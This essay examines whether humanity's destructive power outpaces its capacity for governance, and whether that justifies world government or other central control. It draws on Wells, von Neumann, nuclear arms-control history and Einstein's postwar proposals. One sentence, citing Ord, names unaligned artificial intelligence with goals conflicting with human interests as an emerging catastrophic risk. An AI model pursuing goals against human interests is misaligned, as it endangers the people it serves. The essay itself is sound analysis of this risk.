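# The race between destructive power and governance, and the case for central control

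## What does the thesis claim, and how does it lead to centralisation?

The race thesis is the claim that humanity's power to destroy grows faster than its ability to govern that power, so that catastrophe becomes likely unless something changes. The English novelist H. G. Wells put forward a version in 1914, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell campaigned on another after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since applied similar reasoning to technologies that do not yet exist. Some who hold the thesis conclude that humanity must bring dangerous technology under central control, and in the strongest version under a world government. Others accept the thesis but reject central control, often because they regard concentrated power as at least as dangerous.

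*Destructive power* here means how much harm people can do, how cheaply they can do it, and how many of them can. It therefore increases if a weapon falls to a hundredth of its old price, even if the weapon gets no stronger. *Governance capacity* means the ability of institutions to prevent harmful uses of a technology and to settle conflicts over it. The two have no common unit, so the comparison is looser than the word "race" suggests. If destructive power grows faster, more and more of the harm people could do is beyond what institutions can reliably prevent.

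### The argument in five steps

1. Destructive power grows.
2. Governance capacity grows more slowly.
3. A wide enough gap between the two makes catastrophe likely.
4. Only centralisation can close the gap.
5. Humanity should therefore centralise control.

*Centralisation* means moving final control over a dangerous capability from many actors to one or a few, and a *central authority* is any body that holds such control. For example, a government that admits foreign inspectors but may expel them at any time has kept final control.

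The third step is that a low yearly risk of catastrophe gives no lasting protection unless it keeps falling. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Even if the gap never widens, the chance comes to about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and approaches certainty over longer periods. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance of catastrophe over all future time is about 18 per cent.

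Someone who accepts all this can respond in several ways without centralising anything. Governments can slow the dangerous technology by withholding money or licences. They can improve existing institutions, through better inspection or a new treaty. They can build defences, so that a given attack or accident does less harm. A treaty was enough in the case of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Companies began making them in the 1920s and 1930s, and scientists discovered in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Fifteen years later, a worldwide ban on their production was coming into effect, as Carl Sagan noted in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). States achieved this by agreement and remained sovereign. A ban on a weapon is harder to agree on, because weapons, unlike CFCs, can give a state a military advantage.

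A defender of centralisation will reply that the alternatives also depend on central control, even if they don't appear to. A state that slows down alone hands the lead to its rivals, so all states must slow down together, and somebody must deal with the last government that refuses. The disagreement over the fourth step is largely about whether independent governments can hold one another to an agreement without a higher authority.

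The fifth step does not follow from the fourth either. Even if centralisation were the only way to close the gap, a central authority might abuse its power or make one enormous mistake, and people would have to weigh that risk against the risk it removed. *Pluralism* is the view that control is safer when spread over many independent centres that can check, correct or outlast one another. Pluralists can be as convinced that the gap exists as advocates of world government are.

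### Wells, Sagan and Ord

Wells (1914) made nearly all of this argument three decades before Hiroshima. His novel *The World Set Free* imagines a war in 1956 in which both sides drop atomic bombs. Looking back on the causes, the narrator explains that people commanded more and more energy through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so the power to strike a blow kept growing, but there was "no increase whatever in the ability to escape". Armour and fortifications fell behind. Destruction also became easy enough for "any little body of malcontents" to use, and a man could carry in a handbag the means to wreck half a city. In an episode that illustrates this, bombs destroy the Allied command in Paris, and a young French airman decides that strategy and reasons of state are over and wrecks the enemy headquarters in Berlin with one companion and three bombs. On governance, the narrator describes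 a "fantastic divorce" between the scientific movement and the lawyer-politicians who ran the states.

In the novel, the shock brings the world's rulers together at Brissago, in Switzerland, where they voluntarily begin remaking the political order. Wells stated the book's main thesis directly in a preface he added in 1921. He argued that scientific knowledge had made separate sovereign states impossible, and that keeping them risked disaster and perhaps human extinction.

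Wells's best-known formulation is in his popular history of the world, *The Outline of History* (1920, vol. 2, ch. 41, sec. 4): "Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe." A longer sentence, about civilisation rather than human history, also circulates under his name. The education Wells had in mind was political, meant to prepare people for what he called a Federal World State. He complained that the new League of Nations deferred to sovereignty when the world needed to merge it.

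Wells listed five pressures towards world control: the destructiveness of modern war, economic integration, public health, labour standards and air travel. The race thesis concerns only the first, so refuting it would leave much of his argument for a world state intact. He hoped for a democratic state that had no armies, protected free criticism, and employed so many teachers that large police forces disappeared. That last hope fits poorly with the handbag bomb he described in 1914. Merging the states would remove the armies they point at each other, but the world state would still need police to stop a small group with a bomb.

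After the First World War, Wells also pressed the case in essays. *The Salvaging of Civilisation* (1921) opens with the race thesis, claiming that the war had revealed both an accumulation of destructive forces and "a profound incapacity to deal with and restrain these forces". In *The Project of a World State*, an essay in the same book, Wells called a politically united world the idea that dominated his public life, but he was much less sure that anyone could bring it about. In the 1921 preface to the novel, he found a conception of world rule only in the labour movement, and warned that this route to central authority led through a violent revolution that might achieve nothing except social destruction.

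Sagan extended the thesis to other planets, imagining many intelligent species that discover science and, almost at once, the means to destroy themselves. Some of them, he wrote, "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. He called this stage a civilisation's adolescence, which implies that the danger is temporary for those who survive it. Elsewhere in the book he traced many of the dangers to humanity having become powerful without becoming equally wise. But he thought politics could change quickly. In a commentary that he recorded for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*, and that circulates as *Our Technological Adolescence*, he welcomed the fall of walls that had kept ideological enemies apart.

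Sagan's remedies point away from a world state. He called for changes in government, industry, ethics, economics and religion, within decades or even years, and he wanted self-sufficient human communities on other planets. He thought the species would be safer the more worlds people inhabited and the more their values differed. He also considered a simpler society in which an authoritarian theocracy strictly controls new knowledge, but judged it unstable because envy, ambition and competition would eventually lead somebody to seize a forbidden advantage.

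The plan to settle other worlds has a timing problem. Sagan believed that existing technology could put bases on Mars in less than a human lifetime, without doubling space budgets. More than thirty years later nobody lives there, and a base that depends on supplies from Earth would protect against very little. Sagan himself treated keeping the Earth habitable as the urgent task.

The most influential recent statement of the thesis is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord writes that technology has given humanity the capacity to destroy itself, while humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humanity's power had grown exponentially for several centuries without matching growth in its wisdom or its ability to protect itself. In his account, nuclear weapons were the first of the resulting risks, followed by climate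 change. He expects engineered pandemics and unaligned artificial intelligence (systems whose goals conflict with human interests) to add to them this century.

Ord calls the situation unsustainable and thinks the next few centuries will settle it one way or the other. He proposes that we manage today's risks, avert tomorrow's, and become the kind of society that never poses such risks to itself again. A world government might be one attempt at such a society, but so might stronger treaties or a culture that takes the distant future more seriously. Because Ord leaves the choice of institution open, a reader who cites his diagnosis in favour of a world state has to supply the fourth step from another source.

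### What "wisdom" means

Writers disagree over remedies partly because they use "wisdom" to mean at least three different things. These roughly match the "maturity, coordination and foresight" that Ord says humanity lacks.

One is individual morality, meaning how much people care about others and how well they restrain themselves. Wells gave this a large place, crediting religion and education with holding back the impulses that divide people, and expecting a simplified common religion to underpin the world state. Better morals would surely help, but they can do only so much about widely available weapons. If any of a million people can cause a disaster, raising the average standard of conduct does not change how the worst few behave.

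Another is knowledge of consequences. People can mean well and still not know what their inventions will do. Sagan's list of dates mostly shows this kind of failure. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but on his account nobody understood the global effects of a thermonuclear war until 1983. The natural remedy is research, with some caution until the results come in. Centralisation does not cure ignorance, because a single authority can be as mistaken as many governments and may have fewer rivals to point out the mistake.

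The remaining sense is institutional capacity, which this account calls governance capacity. Suppose two decent governments are well informed about a terrible new weapon, and each would prefer that neither built it. But neither can see into the other's laboratories, and each fears being the only one without the weapon, so both build it. Inspections that both sides trusted, or an enforceable agreement, might well change that outcome, while more kindness or better forecasts might not.

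The case for centralisation depends on this institutional sense, but it is easy to argue for it using evidence about one of the other senses. A century of cruelty is evidence about people's morals. It is weaker evidence that institutions cannot control a particular technology, because institutions exist partly to restrain people who are not good. Similarly, better education among citizens does not prove that governments have learned to restrain one another.

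### Three forms of central authority

"Central control" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean three things. A *world government* is a political authority above all states that can make laws and enforce them on those states. Under *international control*, an international body controls one technology and states keep their other powers. Under the *dominance of one state*, a single country is strong enough to stop everyone else from using a dangerous capability, whether or not they consent. People have different reasons for wanting each of these.

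Wells argued that sovereign states with armies will always be liable to fight, and that science keeps making their wars worse. If he is right, the problem is sovereignty itself, which is a reason for world government. His argument gives much less support to an agency that controls only atomic bombs, because states could still fight with other weapons and might build new bombs once a war had begun.

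An argument from the physical features of a technology supports a narrower conclusion. When a weapon requires a scarce material and large, visible factories, an agency that watches them may be able to control the weapon. This is no reason for the agency to levy taxes or write criminal law as well. Wells blurred the distinction when he counted the need for world control of the air-ways among the pressures towards a world state. Governments later dealt with civil aviation through a 1944 convention and a specialised body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and kept sovereignty over their own airspace.

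A dominant state is attractive because it could act quickly. It already has an army and an intelligence service, and it need not wait for a treaty. It gains that speed by acting without other countries' consent, so anyone who wants a world government because it would represent all peoples has a reason to oppose dominance by a single state. The dominant state would also keep its own weapons, and other countries would have a motive to arm themselves before it could stop them, which could speed up the race that dominance was supposed to end.

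Objections also don't apply equally to every form of central control. The fear of a tyranny with no outside refuge is a strong objection to a world government but hardly applies to an aviation agency. An agency's members can leave, which is a serious problem for it but irrelevant to a state that rules by force.

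## Has destructive power grown faster than the capacity to govern it?

The first two steps of the argument imply a widening gap between destructive power and the capacity to govern it. There are good reasons to expect such a gap, but it is harder to show that one has opened and kept widening, because the usual figures measure different things and several have fallen since the 1980s.

### Why a gap might open

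The American sociologist William Ogburn offered a general explanation in 1922. He argued that material culture, such as machines and factories, usually changes first, and that the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it change after a delay, which he called cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents. Machinery had made work far more dangerous, but an injured American worker generally had to sue his employer for compensation, and often waited a year or more for it. The states later passed laws that made payment almost automatic.

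Ogburn also expected technology to speed up. *William Fielding Ogburn*, an account of his theory, explains that new inventions combine old ones, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the stock of inventions. Ten devices make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Ogburn suspected that government accumulates this way less than technology does, but admitted this was little more than a guess.

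The race thesis inherits a weakness from the theory, which is that measuring a lag requires a judgment about when the adjustment should have come. Ogburn dated American forest conservation from about 1904 and judged that it should have begun at least 25 years earlier, but the earlier date is his opinion about good policy. He conceded that it was debatable whether American foreign policy, the example closest to the race thesis, had fallen behind at all. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it survived because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. The same study notes a brief revival when atomic power arrived. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis altogether, partly because it presumes that the parts of a culture normally fit together.

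Even if Ogburn was right, a lag does not by itself show that destructive power is outgrowing governance. If institutions always arrived 25 years late, the delay would be constant and would become more dangerous only if inventions became more destructive or came closer together. Ogburn expected inventions to come closer together and lags to pile up, perhaps until people cleared many of them at once in something like a revolution.

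The need for consent adds a further delay. An invention needs only one success anywhere, while a treaty that works by consensus fails if a single government refuses. If each of 190 governments independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that they all accept is about 15 per cent (0.99¹⁹⁰). If each of 190 laboratories independently has a 1 per cent chance of making some dangerous discovery, the chance that at least one makes it is about 85 per cent. The calculation exaggerates the difficulty of agreement because real governments bargain and follow one another, and an agreement between two powers avoids most of that difficulty. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, failed for the third time in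 a row to agree on a review of the treaty, even after four weeks of talks in which they repeatedly weakened the text.

### Von Neumann on the size of states

In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, traced the problem to geography. He argued that human habits and reaction times fix the pace at which people do things, so faster machines did more to extend an operation over a larger area than to shorten it. There was room for this from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, because industry could expand into new territory and political units could grow, but that room was running out by the middle of the twentieth century.

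The effect appeared first in war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications alone might have made Russia too small as well, and nuclear weapons completed the process. He expected existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

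Von Neumann did not recommend a world state, even though one looks like the obvious remedy if states are too small. He also rejected banning dangerous technologies, which he called a "pseudosolution", for three reasons. First, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long; he thought even military secrecy held for perhaps five years. Second, a ban would run against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation. Third, a state that broke the ban would gain an advantage, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide, and an authority able to do that would need such scope and perfection that its existence would mean states had already settled their conflicts. This third reason also counts against the fourth step of the argument for centralisation, because it suggests that a world authority strong enough to close the gap could arise only after the gap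 had closed.

He would have preferred to abolish war but doubted that the wish to do so would last, since revulsion at the First World War had faded within twenty years. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought new political forms would be necessary but warned that first guesses about such changes are mostly wrong.

Von Neumann's favourite example, climate control, suggests that he was too pessimistic about bans. He expected it to create problems far more complex than the nuclear ones, and he was sure that people would exploit it once they could. The United States seeded clouds over enemy supply routes in south-east Asia between 1967 and 1972, but in 1977 governments signed a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification without having to forbid meteorology. But they gave up little, because rainmaking had proved a weak weapon and the climate control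 that von Neumann foresaw has not arrived.

### How much more harm can people do?

Explosive yield is the measure of destructive power that has grown fastest. The largest conventional bomb of the Second World War, the British Grand Slam, exploded with the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons, more than two thousand times as much. Less than nine years later, on 1 March 1954, the American test Castle Bravo produced 15 million tons, a thousand times the Hiroshima yield and about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

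Harm grew much less than explosive yield. The radius of blast damage increases roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a thousandfold increase in yield destroys about a hundred times the area. A conventional raid had also already done as much harm as the Hiroshima bomb. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American bombers burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed less than 5 square miles and killed a comparable number, but delivering it took only one bomber.

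After that, the growth in explosive power slowed. The largest nuclear explosion remains a Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961. According to figures the US Department of Energy released in 1994, the combined yield of the American arsenal peaked at about 20,000 megatons in 1960. By 1994 it had fallen by almost nine-tenths, largely because accurate missiles can destroy their targets with smaller warheads.

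The military historian Trevor Dupuy compiled a much longer series in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980). His theoretical lethality index multiplies a weapon's rate of fire by factors for the number of people each strike could hit, the likelihood of disabling them, range, accuracy and reliability, and it assumes that the enemy stands packed in formation. Hand-to-hand weapons score about 23, the US Army's rifle of 1903 about 500, and a 20-kiloton nuclear bomb about 49 million. Dupuy knew that real armies spread out. By his figures, an army of 100,000 covered about one square kilometre in antiquity and about 2,750 in the Second World War, and the share of troops killed or wounded in a day of battle fell while the index rose. Cities cannot spread out as armies do, so dispersion protects civilians much less. The index also omits the cost of a weapon.

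Unlike the index, the number of nuclear warheads has fallen since its peak of about 70,000 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, 83 per cent fewer than at the peak. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert.

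The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. They are dismantling fewer each year, so the decline may be nearly over. Usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. Russia accounts for about 90 of these in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), though Kristensen and Korda attribute part of the Russian rise to better information. China added about 20 warheads, and India and North Korea about 10 each. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

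Warhead counts are also a poor guide to maximum harm. A few hundred warheads would be enough to destroy a country's largest cities, and thousands more would fall on smaller targets or on places already in ruins. Possible deaths therefore rose less steeply than the arsenals did up to 1986, and have fallen less steeply since.

The cost of nuclear weapons and the number of actors able to build them have changed slowly. A bomb still requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make, and after eighty years only nine states have nuclear weapons. Even rich states struggle to replace their ageing missiles. The American Sentinel missile will cost about 81 per cent more than first projected, according to Kristensen and Korda, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late.

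Biology has changed faster. In 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature, from mail-order DNA, reportedly for about 100,000 dollars. But they were specialists with a proper laboratory, and the skill to use an ingredient can stay scarce even when the ingredient becomes cheap. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far short of the half a city that Wells imagined a man with a handbag could wreck.

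The claim that maximum harm keeps growing therefore fits 1945 to about 1960 much better than the decades since. The claim that causing harm takes fewer and fewer resources may well fit the present, but it depends more on forecasts about biology than on past attacks.

### Has governance kept up?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, although nuclear-armed states have fought many wars. It is unclear how much institutions contributed to this. Fear of retaliation, a moral taboo or luck may explain most of it. The fall in warhead numbers is clearer evidence of governance capacity, because governments chose it, partly through treaties with inspections, and carried it out over decades.

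Deaths in war seem to be a more general measure, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the figures. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has killed a much smaller share of humanity since 1945, and that trade, democracy and international organisations help to explain why. But a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so a long quiet period can occur by chance. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), examined wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that a constant underlying risk could have produced the whole record, including the peace since 1945. That peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

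Clauset's result means that the decline is not firm proof that governance has caught up. Pinker may still be right, because a real improvement could be too recent to detect. More recent figures are also discouraging. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most in any year since its series began in 1946. Even a world with fewer war deaths in most decades might still face a greater risk of one war that killed hundreds of millions.

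Arms control has gone backwards. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not accept and wanted China included in any new agreement. The treaty's expiry also ended the official declarations that outside estimates of the two arsenals had partly relied on.

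No replacement is in sight. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Daryl Kimball pointed out in an editorial, Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that the three countries have held a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, and that it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

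The United States and Russia still use some risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. They notify each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a 24-hour centre for urgent messages. China has far fewer such arrangements with Russia and almost none with the United States.

New START's expiry supports a more modest version of the race thesis, in which the gap between destructive power and governance can widen even in years when nobody invents a worse weapon. The treaty's limits lapsed on a fixed date, but the knowledge of how to build warheads remains, so governments have to keep renewing agreements just to maintain existing controls.

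### Is there a common scale?

Destructive power and the capacity to govern it have no common unit, so the answer depends on which figures a writer compares. A writer who compares bomb yields with the number of binding arms treaties will conclude that governance is falling behind, but one who compares warhead numbers with war deaths per head may find that both have fallen since 1986.

Ogburn's method would at least put the comparison in years. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. The Montreal Protocol came in 1987, 13 years after the discovery that CFCs attack the ozone layer. Delays that shortened from one dangerous technology to the next would count against the thesis. But the length of a delay depends on the starting date chosen. Measured from the first production of CFCs, the delay was more than half a century, and by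 then much of the damage was under way.

A better common scale is the yearly probability of catastrophe. New weapons and cheaper weapons raise it, while inspections, safer procedures and fewer crises lower it. The race thesis is then that this probability will rise, or at least stay high, unless something changes. Nobody can measure the probability directly, but stated this way, the thesis leads to predictions that could prove wrong.

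The claim that destructive power has grown faster than the capacity to govern it would be much less plausible if the means of mass killing became cheap and widely available for several decades and attacks did not become more frequent or deadlier. The same is true if governments repeatedly brought dangerous technologies under lasting control before they spread. A rising number of serious crises and false alarms among nuclear states would support the claim, as would several more treaties lapsing without replacement. A defender who answered every success by saying that the catastrophe had not happened yet would no longer be making a testable claim.

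### What survival can tell us

The most familiar evidence against the thesis is that people have lived with nuclear weapons for more than eighty years without a nuclear war. The usual reply is that they have come close to one. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, lists thirteen cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board the submarine, said that the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but that other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

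On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the sensors. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, with only minutes to do so.

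In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Such a failure is fairly easy to remedy, and ECFR considers a launch-notification agreement between China, Russia and the United States one of the more feasible next steps.

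Near misses are hard to convert into a probability, because in every case something or somebody prevented the disaster. If each of the thirteen incidents had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one doing so was about 12 per cent, but with a 10 per cent chance each, it was about 75 per cent. The historical accounts do not show which figure is more accurate.

The 81 years without nuclear war are limited evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the risk were a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would still be about 44 per cent. The yearly risk would have to be about 3.6 per cent for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

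Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors will tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped them out. Their main concern was natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the chance that observers survive if it happens. Among the histories that leave observers, the share containing a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this share is about 9 per cent, so survivors who estimated the risk from the frequency of catastrophes in their own past would greatly underestimate it. As Q approaches zero, so does the share, for any P below 100 per cent.

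Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that looking back only as survivors biases estimates of risk in the way that studying only surviving companies biases estimates of business failure. To see why he might be right, take the extreme case of a catastrophe that nobody could survive, and suppose the past risk was equally likely to have been 90 per cent or 10 per cent. Anyone who looks back will find a clean record in both cases, so the record alone cannot decide between them. But the person looking back also knows that humanity survived, which had a 10 per cent chance if the risk was high and a 90 per cent chance if it was low. Survival is therefore evidence for the lower risk, and raises its probability from 50 to 90 per cent.

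One objection is that people could never have observed their own extinction, so their existence should not count as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad makes this hard to accept. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death. The comparison is less convincing for people born after the danger had passed because, unlike the prisoner, they did not live through it. Philosophers still disagree about whether someone's mere existence can be evidence of this kind.

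The dispute matters less for nuclear war, because even a very large one would probably leave survivors who would know that it had happened. If Q is 90 per cent, a true risk of 50 per cent would appear as about 47 per cent, a small distortion. The problem is much more serious for threats that might kill everyone, such as the worst engineered pandemics.

A greater limitation for the race thesis is that we can infer little from survival about whether the risk has risen or fallen. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war was 1.5 per cent in the first half of the period since 1945 and 0.5 per cent in the second. The chance of getting through all 81 years without a nuclear war would be about 44 per cent. It would be exactly the same if the risk had instead risen from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, as the race thesis would suggest.

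## Why did people call for world government after the atomic bomb?

In August 1945, campaigners for world government reasoned from the history of war because they did not yet have decades of nuclear peace to draw on. They argued that sovereign states with their own armies sooner or later fight, that the next war between great powers would be atomic, and that no defence existed against atomic bombs. They concluded that states had to hand their weapons to an authority above them. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell both argued along these lines, and a popular movement, strongest in the United States, did so for about five years.

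The United Nations did not satisfy these campaigners. Governments had signed its Charter in June 1945, six weeks before Hiroshima. The Charter let every state keep its army and gave five great powers a veto in the Security Council. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, recalled that the American peace movement had united behind the Charter, which the Senate approved by 89 votes to 2, but that the bomb reopened the old quarrels almost at once. Some groups still thought the UN was the most anyone could get for the time being, while others decided it was already out of date.

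### Sovereignty, war and the bomb

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, defended the claim about sovereignty most fully in *The Anatomy of Peace*, a bestseller that appeared shortly before the public knew of the bomb. Reves argued that groups fight when each holds unrestricted sovereign power, and stop when they transfer that power to a larger unit. England and Scotland, for example, fought for centuries before they shared a crown and then a parliament. He thought treaties could not prevent war in the same way because each party stays free to break them.

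A common government often does keep the peace, but only while enough people accept it. Americans had shared a federal government for more than seventy years before they fought a civil war that killed over 600,000 people, and China was sliding back into civil war when the book was published.

Einstein recommended Reves's book and reasoned in much the same way. In a 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* article, which a New Zealand newspaper titled *Control of Atomic Bomb*, he wrote that atomic energy "has not created a new problem". He argued that wars were inevitable as long as powerful sovereign states existed, and that the bomb had only made war more destructive. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that the broadcaster Raymond Swing had ghost-written the article, but the ideas were Einstein's own and older than the bomb. In a 1934 piece included in Ocean Sur's anthology *Albert Einstein* (2024), he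 claimed that nations would disarm "at one blow or not at all", because each would want to be ready for war as long as war was possible.

The bomb made people expect war between sovereign states to be more destructive, but it did little to show that such war was inevitable. In 1945 Einstein thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but would leave enough educated people and books to rebuild civilisation. By the time of *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947), he expected little civilisation to survive.

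Einstein thought sovereign states fought mostly out of fear. In a 1947 open letter to the UN General Assembly, which Ocean Sur reprints, he wrote that leaders had to act as if war would eventually come, since no reliable authority existed to prevent it. They gathered uranium, stationed troops abroad and kept military secrets, and each precaution made other governments more afraid. On this account, two governments can end up at war without either having wanted one. Einstein did not think ideology was the main cause, and expected much the same rivalry if the United States and the Soviet Union had both been capitalist, communist or monarchist.

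Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review of Literature*, appealed to a wider public in "Modern Man Is Obsolete", an editorial of 18 August 1945 that he soon expanded into a short book. He argued that the bomb had made national rivalry and national institutions obsolete overnight, and that people had to choose between world government and destruction. He suggested that anyone who thought people too competitive for world government should, to be consistent, abolish modern science and industry instead. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), published the same day, had "One World or None" in its headline, a phrase that atomic scientists soon borrowed.

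*One World or None* (1946) was a cheap paperback of essays that the new Federation of American Scientists put together. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, described what one atomic bomb would do to New York and estimated that it would kill about 300,000 people. Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, argued that there was no defence. Air defences in the Second World War did well if they shot down one bomber in ten. Even if a future defence stopped nine in ten, ten bombers out of a hundred would get through, and with an atomic bomb each they could destroy ten cities. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could match the American work in about five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little sooner than that.

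These essays made a strong case that cities could not be protected, but that does not show that only a world government could prevent an attack. Many of the contributors were more interested in controlling atomic energy than in merging states. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* notes that most early activists among the atomic scientists saw world government as the best solution but pursued more immediate goals. According to the same source, Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explained in a statement for the Chicago group that a world government was unlikely to arrive before the arms race did its damage.

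Another possible answer to the lack of a defence was *deterrence*, preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars, and that a state could do this by making sure it could strike back. Deterrence requires no authority above states, and if it works, the argument that sovereignty leads to atomic war fails.

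### Einstein's plan for government by consent

Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. He wanted one person from each country to write the constitution, because he thought a group of six or seven would probably fail. The Soviet Union would prepare the first draft, to reduce its distrust of the two countries that had the bomb. Smaller states could join afterwards or stay out. He rejected a gradual approach because the United States would keep the bomb secret in the meantime and convince no one of its good intentions.

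The world government would be given the secret of the bomb. The theologian Niebuhr (1945) pointed out in *The Atomic Issue* that this was a weak offer, because the scientific principles were well known and only a fraction of the process was secret. Einstein himself conceded that the United States would not keep its lead for long. Uranium and factories were harder to obtain than knowledge, so a plan to control the bomb had to deal with them.

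Einstein wanted to give the world government power over all military matters. He also wanted it to be able to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, because he believed such oppression leads to war. He named Spain and Argentina as examples. He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he did not regard this as a threat to peace and did not ask the country to change. The exemption was prudent, since Stalin would never have joined otherwise, but it meant the new government would have applied its main rule about internal affairs to weak states and excused a strong one.

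Kant had feared in the 1790s that a world government would become a tyranny. When Einstein was asked whether he feared this, he replied "Of course I do", but said he feared another war more. He offered little argument that war was the greater risk, other than the destructiveness of the new weapons.

By 1947 the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Einstein blamed both sides. In *Atomic War or Peace* he criticised the United States for refusing to promise not to use the bomb first, though he accepted that it must keep bombs to deter others. He now favoured inviting the Soviet Union to join a world government and going ahead without it if it refused, though he saw "great peril" in that course.

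He proposed a partial world government to reduce that peril. It would keep no military secrets, admit Soviet observers to every session and remain open to new members. Voters in each member country would elect its representatives by secret ballot. Members would keep only local police of their own. They would pool their other forces and station them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments. He preferred to limit the government to security but suspected it might need some economic powers. No member could secede, and he recognised that this created a risk of civil war.

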